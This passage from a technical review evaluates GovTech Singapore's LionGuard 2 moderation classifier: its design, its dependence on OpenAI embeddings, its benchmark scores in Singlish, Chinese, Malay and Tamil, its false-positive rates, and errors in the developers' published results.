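| Severity levels | None | Two, for four of the six categories |

### Was a small classifier the right choice?

In an early pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan and colleagues compared their design with a larger alternative, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter moderation model, LlamaGuard-3-8B.

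| | OpenAI embeddings and small classifier | Fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1, internal test | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| F1, RabakBench Singlish | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Training time | 60 seconds on a CPU | 16 hours on an A100 GPU |

Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning larger models "did not offer a better result". That is true of the internal test, but LlamaGuard scored 4 points higher on RabakBench (they describe the gap as 3%). They report only one training configuration for LlamaGuard, so more tuning might have improved it. The final LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on RabakBench, but they give no result for LlamaGuard trained on the final data.

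The 60 seconds almost certainly exclude the embedding step. At the reported 250 tokens a second, a minute is only enough for 15,000 tokens, or about half a token per sentence. The developers can store and reuse the embeddings, which makes later experiments quick. But 16 hours on one GPU is not a serious obstacle for a government agency that retrains a few times a year.

The better argument for the small classifier is that it costs less to run. An agency hosting LlamaGuard would realistically need a GPU to check live traffic, whereas LionGuard 2 needs only an ordinary processor and an embedding service. Gabriel Chua, one of the developers, said in Thian's article on the launch that they had prioritised low-resource training and use so that more people could adopt such filters.

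Most of LionGuard 2's language understanding comes from OpenAI's embedding model, whose size is not public, so it is misleading for Tan and colleagues to present the result as evidence that small models can outperform large ones. The embedding also accounts for nearly all of the running time.

### Dependence on OpenAI

The first LionGuard could run entirely on an agency's own computers because its embedding model, BGE Large, is open. LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's embeddings, which are better but can't be generated on an agency's own computers.

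The new classifier also works with only one embedding model, because it was trained on that model's 3,072 numbers and another model would produce different numbers for the same text. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that any update to the embedding model would require retraining and new tests. GovTech can retrain quickly, but outsiders don't have the full training data, so they would have to wait for GovTech to release new weights.

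The comments in the released code wrongly name text-embedding-3-small as the embedding model. It produces 1,536 numbers per text by default, but the classifier takes 3,072. GovTech's sample code correctly uses text-embedding-3-large.

### LionGuard 2.1 and LionGuard 2 Lite

GovTech has released two variants that use different embedding models. According to the sample code on GovTech's demo page, LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, so users send their texts to Google instead of OpenAI. LionGuard 2 Lite uses EmbeddingGemma, which users can download and run themselves. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* describes it as an open model with 300 million parameters, available to anyone who accepts Google's licence.

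The classifiers in LionGuard 2 and LionGuard 2.1 each have 849,000 parameters, while Lite's has 259,000. The same design would have 259,000 parameters if its input were 768 numbers, the standard length of an EmbeddingGemma embedding.

Lite is the obvious choice for anyone who can't send data to an outside company, but GovTech does not appear to have published test scores for either variant. There is some reason to expect Lite to be less accurate. When Tan and colleagues tried the open embedding model BGE-M3, F1 on RabakBench Singlish was 51.9, compared with 88.1 for OpenAI's model. They did not test EmbeddingGemma, which may do better. Anyone considering Lite would do well to test it on their own texts first.

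GovTech Singapore's model list on Hugging Face includes no newer LionGuard and shows that all three models were last updated on 18 November 2025. Google has since released successors to both embedding models behind the variants. Google says EmbeddingGemma 2 is slightly smaller than the original, performs better on text and code, and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Gemini Embedding 2 produces embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the same size as those from the model LionGuard 2.1 uses. A developer who switched to it without retraining the classifier would therefore probably get no error message, but the scores would be unreliable.

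## How accurate is it, and how far can the test results be trusted?

LionGuard 2 is much better than the first version, and in Singlish it beat every outside system its developers compared it with. It is weak in Tamil. Most of the published tests also favor filters that flag a lot, so they are little help in judging how often LionGuard 2 would block harmless messages. An outside evaluation that measured false alarms found many on some kinds of text.

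### The 17 test sets

Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 on 17 sets of texts. One is internal and contains 13,307 forum comments and rewritten queries. Twelve are the Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions of RabakBench, SGHateCheck and SGToxicGuard. RabakBench covers all six harm categories, while the other two focus on hate. The last four are general English sets: BeaverTails, SORRY-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests and a moderation test set from OpenAI.

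There were seven comparison systems. Six came from outside: OpenAI Moderation, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. The seventh was the first LionGuard. Each system had to label every text safe or unsafe at a threshold of 0.5, with these F1 scores:

| Test set | LionGuard 2 | First LionGuard | Best outside rival |
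| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | 77.0 | 53.7 | 57.1 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 58.4 | 69.6 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Chinese | 87.8 | 57.1 | 69.7 (OpenAI) |
| RabakBench, Malay | 78.4 | 70.7 | 74.0 (Google) |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 69.1 | 73.4 (Google) |
| SGHateCheck, Singlish | 98.8 | 45.5 | 89.6 (OpenAI) |
| SGHateCheck, Chinese | 92.1 | 37.4 | 79.1 (Llama Guard 3) |
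| SGHateCheck, Malay | 97.4 | 22.9 | 89.3 (Google) |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 64.5 | 17.4 | 75.3 (Microsoft) |
| SGToxicGuard, Singlish | 99.7 | 24.2 | 94.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SGToxicGuard, Chinese | 98.2 | 10.7 | 90.8 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SGToxicGuard, Malay | 99.2 | 9.6 | 92.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SGToxicGuard, Tamil | 71.5 | 7.4 | 87.6 (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | 73.7 | 35.0 | 76.4 (Amazon) |
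| SORRY-Bench | 73.7 | 31.6 | 62.5 (Llama Guard 3) |
| OpenAI's set | 70.5 | 55.8 | 82.2 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 34.7 | 98.0 (Llama Guard 4) |

The Chinese and Malay columns in Tan and colleagues' results table appear to be swapped, so the table above switches them back.

LionGuard 2 scored highest on 12 of the 17 test sets, including every Singlish, Chinese and Malay one. It also scored highest on two of the four general English sets. On OpenAI's set, every outside rival scored higher, although Microsoft's lead (70.6 to 70.5) is negligible.

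LionGuard 2 did not get the top score on any Tamil test set, and on RabakBench it scored lower in Tamil than its predecessor. The embedding model is probably part of the reason. Chua and colleagues used the same OpenAI embeddings to measure how similar Singlish texts were to their human-checked translations. On a scale where 100 means identical, Malay scored 73, Chinese 67 and Tamil only 31. A classifier that learned from Singlish can therefore apply less of what it learned to the same message in Tamil.

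### Misspellings and cases written by native speakers

To test LionGuard 2 on messy text, Tan and colleagues made five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench and added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6, and OpenAI's filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The first LionGuard's score rose from 58.4 to 64.2. The noise may have led the older classifier to flag more texts, since it can't have made them easier to understand.

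Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They included tricky ones, such as harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, and labelled the cases themselves. This makes the test a useful check on the others, many of which rely on labels from language models. About four-fifths of the cases are harmful, so it helps to compare LionGuard 2 with a filter that flags everything:

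| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cases | 98 of 117 | 139 of 166 | 72 of 108 |
| Accuracy, LionGuard 2 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| Accuracy, flagging everything | 83.8% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Weighted F1, LionGuard 2 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 41.1 |
| Weighted F1, flagging everything | 76.4 | 76.3 | 53.3 |

In Chinese, LionGuard 2 is barely more accurate than a filter that flags everything, and in Malay it is less accurate. It compares better on weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and safe cases in proportion to their numbers. A filter that flags everything scores zero on the safe cases, while LionGuard 2 gets credit for letting some of them through. Weighted F1 is the fairer measure here, because a filter that blocks every message is useless.

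In Tamil, LionGuard 2 lost on both measures and was right less than half the time. Its closest rival in Chinese and Malay was Microsoft's filter, which had weighted F1 scores of 82.6 and 73.1 respectively. LionGuard 2's lead in Chinese amounts to about five more correct answers out of 117, too few to establish that it is better.

### Weak and missing categories

LionGuard 2 is less accurate at identifying the type of harm. On RabakBench, its F1 score was 72.6 for discriminatory content, 56.1 for insults and 40.0 for physical violence. OpenAI's and Amazon's filters scored 57.7 and 56.5 for violence. On BeaverTails, LionGuard 2's score for violence was 21.6, the lowest of the four systems with a result.

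Tan and colleagues report a dash instead of a score for LionGuard 2 on the more serious level (Level 2) of both hate and self-harm. They explain that a dash marks a category that a system doesn't support or that has "zero-positive" results. LionGuard 2 supports both Level 2 categories, and several rivals have scores for them on the same RabakBench texts, so the texts must include examples of both. One possible explanation is that LionGuard 2 never gave a score above 0.5 in either category. An agency that wants staff alerts for imminent self-harm should test the Level 2 self-harm score before relying on it.

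### Why RabakBench favours LionGuard 2

RabakBench is the broadest of the Singaporean test sets, but it is not independent of LionGuard 2. The same four people wrote both papers, and both projects use the same harm categories and the same three models to label text. LionGuard 2 was trained on texts that all three labelled the same way, and RabakBench's labels are their majority vote. If the three models make the same labelling mistakes, LionGuard 2 can score higher by repeating them, and competing models can score lower for classifying those texts correctly.

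Part of RabakBench consists of texts that Chua and colleagues generated to fool five existing filters: the first LionGuard, Llama Guard 3, and the filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. These texts lower the scores of those five in particular, and LionGuard 2 was not a target.

The translations may also favour LionGuard 2. Chua and colleagues compared four translation models, using LionGuard 2's embedding model to measure how close each one's output was to the Singlish original. The translations they selected would therefore be relatively easy for LionGuard 2 to recognise.

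The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also have disadvantaged some rivals. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma peaked at thresholds of around 0.1. They used a different test set, but a rival with a better-chosen threshold might well have scored closer to LionGuard 2 on RabakBench.

These points don't explain the 18-point lead in Singlish with any certainty, but they do mean the lead is probably smaller on texts that someone else collected and labelled.

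### What a high F1 score can hide

About 76.6% of the texts in RabakBench are harmful. A filter that flagged all of them would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 76.6% and an F1 of 86.7. LionGuard 2's F1 is 1.4 points higher than that in Singlish and 1.1 points higher in Chinese, but lower in Malay and Tamil. The competing outside models all score far lower, which suggests that they flag too few texts to do well on this test.

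Tan and colleagues do not publish LionGuard 2's false-positive rate, the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags, and it is impossible to work it out from F1 alone. Here are two filters that would both score 88.1 on RabakBench:

- Filter A catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.
- Filter B catches 95% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 68% of safe ones.

With the earlier mix of 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, Filter A would raise about 500 false alarms and Filter B about 6,800. Filter A might be tolerable after some adjustment, but Filter B would make the chatbot unusable.

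Some of the other sets have no safe texts, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this for SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, and say that F1 on these sets reflects recall, but the two measures aren't equal. With precision fixed at 100%, LionGuard 2's F1 of 73.7 on SORRY-Bench corresponds to a recall of 58%, so it seems to have missed about two in five of the harmful requests.

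SGToxicGuard looks like another set of this kind, because Tan and colleagues map all three of its tasks (conversation, question answering and writing tweets) to the hate category and list no safe category.

SGHateCheck originally included non-hateful texts, such as replies that condemn hate speech, but the test may have left them out. Tan and colleagues' conversion table gives these texts no matching category. They evidently dropped unmatched texts from SORRY-Bench, because they count 6,090 texts, exactly 210 for each of the 29 categories that have a match. If they did the same with SGHateCheck, only its hateful texts remained. Ten of the 17 test sets would then contain only harmful texts, and eight of LionGuard 2's 12 wins were on those ten.

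### Does harmful text get through?

LionGuard 2's overall score and its category scores disagree on about 5% of texts, and on more than 10% of the Singlish texts in RabakBench. Because the overall score is usually stricter, Tan and colleagues conclude that the mismatch errs on the side of caution and that "no harmful text escapes moderation".

Their figures don't support this. An agency that used only the overall score would let through the 0.7% of texts that only a category score flagged. More importantly, comparing the scores with each other can't reveal the harmful texts that all of them miss, and the SORRY-Bench results suggest there are many.

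### An outside test with false-positive rates

SEA-SafeguardBench is a test set for Southeast Asian languages, built by researchers at AI Singapore (a national AI programme), Google and the Thai institute VISTEC. It covers English, Malay and Tamil, but not Singlish or Chinese. Its paper, by Tasawong and colleagues, gives the false-positive rates that are missing from LionGuard 2's own report.

The tests used two main kinds of prompt. The general prompts come from existing English safety tests, which professional translators adapted into the other languages. Native speakers wrote the local prompts, both safe and unsafe, about topics in their own country.

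| Prompts | LionGuard 2: F1 | LionGuard 2: safe prompts flagged | Llama Guard 3: F1 | Llama Guard 3: safe prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, English | 81.1 | 46.2% | 84.1 | 12.0% |
| General, Malay | 76.8 | 45.0% | 78.1 | 12.7% |
| General, Tamil | 50.3 | 37.8% | 78.2 | 11.2% |
| Singaporean topics, English | 88.6 | 4.8% | 76.1 | 0.0% |
| Singaporean topics, Tamil | 44.4 | 23.3% | 71.6 | 0.0% |

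LionGuard 2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe general English prompts, the highest rate of any system in the comparison. Most questions to a government chatbot probably look less suspicious, because safety tests often include harmless prompts that look dangerous. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions, since LionGuard 2 counts factual sex education and undirected swearing as unsafe and other test sets may not.

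The prompts about Singaporean topics are probably a better guide to ordinary use. In English, LionGuard 2 had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's filter (66.2) or Microsoft's (48.7). Its scores imply that it caught about 83% of the harmful prompts. With the same accuracy on 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, it would correctly flag about 83 messages and raise 480 false alarms, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. With the same number of messages in Tamil, it would catch about 35 harmful ones and raise 2,330 false alarms.

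A third group of prompts consists of requests for content that encourages behaviour people in a given country consider wrong. LionGuard 2 flagged 37.6% of the safe English prompts about Singapore. The rate drops to 9.1% without the prompts that annotators considered "sensitive" rather than clearly safe or harmful, so many of these false alarms are a matter of judgement.

LionGuard 2 was worse at checking chatbots' answers, which is half of what it is meant to do. On general English answers, its F1 score was 69.7 and it wrongly flagged 40.7% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 79.5 and wrongly flagged 7.4%. LionGuard 2 was trained mostly on forum comments, which may explain why it has trouble with chatbots' longer, more formal answers.

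### How it compares with newer systems

Several stronger moderation models have appeared since Tan and colleagues chose their rivals. The revised version of Chua and colleagues' paper includes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, though not LionGuard 2. Combining the two papers gives these F1 scores on RabakBench:

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
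| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

LionGuard 2 keeps a clear lead in Singlish but no longer leads in Malay, and it is far behind in Tamil. The difference in Chinese of about one point is too small to matter because the two papers' scores for the same rival can differ by several points.

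LionGuard 2's most direct regional competitor is SEA-Guard, from the team behind SEA-SafeguardBench. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes three models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, trained on about 870,000 synthetic examples per language covering local topics such as food, festivals and politics. On the general prompts, the largest model scored an F1 of 88.1 in English, 87.2 in Malay and 85.3 in Tamil, well ahead of LionGuard 2 in all three. It also flagged fewer safe prompts than LionGuard 2, though it still flagged about 30% of them in each language.

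SEA-Guard's developers also designed the test, so their models have the same advantage on it that LionGuard 2 has on RabakBench. The SEA-Guard models need much more computing power than LionGuard 2's small classifier, and their training languages do not include Chinese. The developers report no results for Singlish, so it is unknown whether SEA-Guard would beat LionGuard 2 on the kind of text GovTech built LionGuard 2 to moderate.

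### Errors in the published results

The conference version of Tan and colleagues' report, from November 2025, still contains several mistakes that were in the earlier version:

- **Chinese and Malay.** One table gives LionGuard 2's RabakBench scores as 87.8 in Chinese and 78.4 in Malay, and another gives the reverse. The first is probably right. Chua and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 scored 54 in Chinese and 66 in Malay, which matches the second table only if its columns are swapped. Amazon's missing score is in the same column for all three Singaporean test sets, so the swap probably affects all of them.
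- **Qwen3 embeddings.** In the comparison of embedding models, Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 87.2 on the internal test, ahead of 77.0 for the OpenAI model that the developers chose as the best. Qwen3's Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores are also identical to those of a model from Cohere, so someone probably copied part of the row by mistake.
- **Microsoft's Tamil score.** The native-speaker test lists an accuracy of 66.7% and a weighted F1 of 25.7. This combination is impossible, because a filter with that accuracy on these cases would score at least 53. Amazon's score is also 25.7, which suggests another copying error.
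- **The size of the lead.** Tan and colleagues claim margins of 8–25% over the next-best system in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. The smallest lead is actually 4.4 points, on RabakBench Malay.
- **The noise test.** LionGuard 2 starts from 87.1 on the clean Singlish texts, but its score for the same test set is 88.1 elsewhere.
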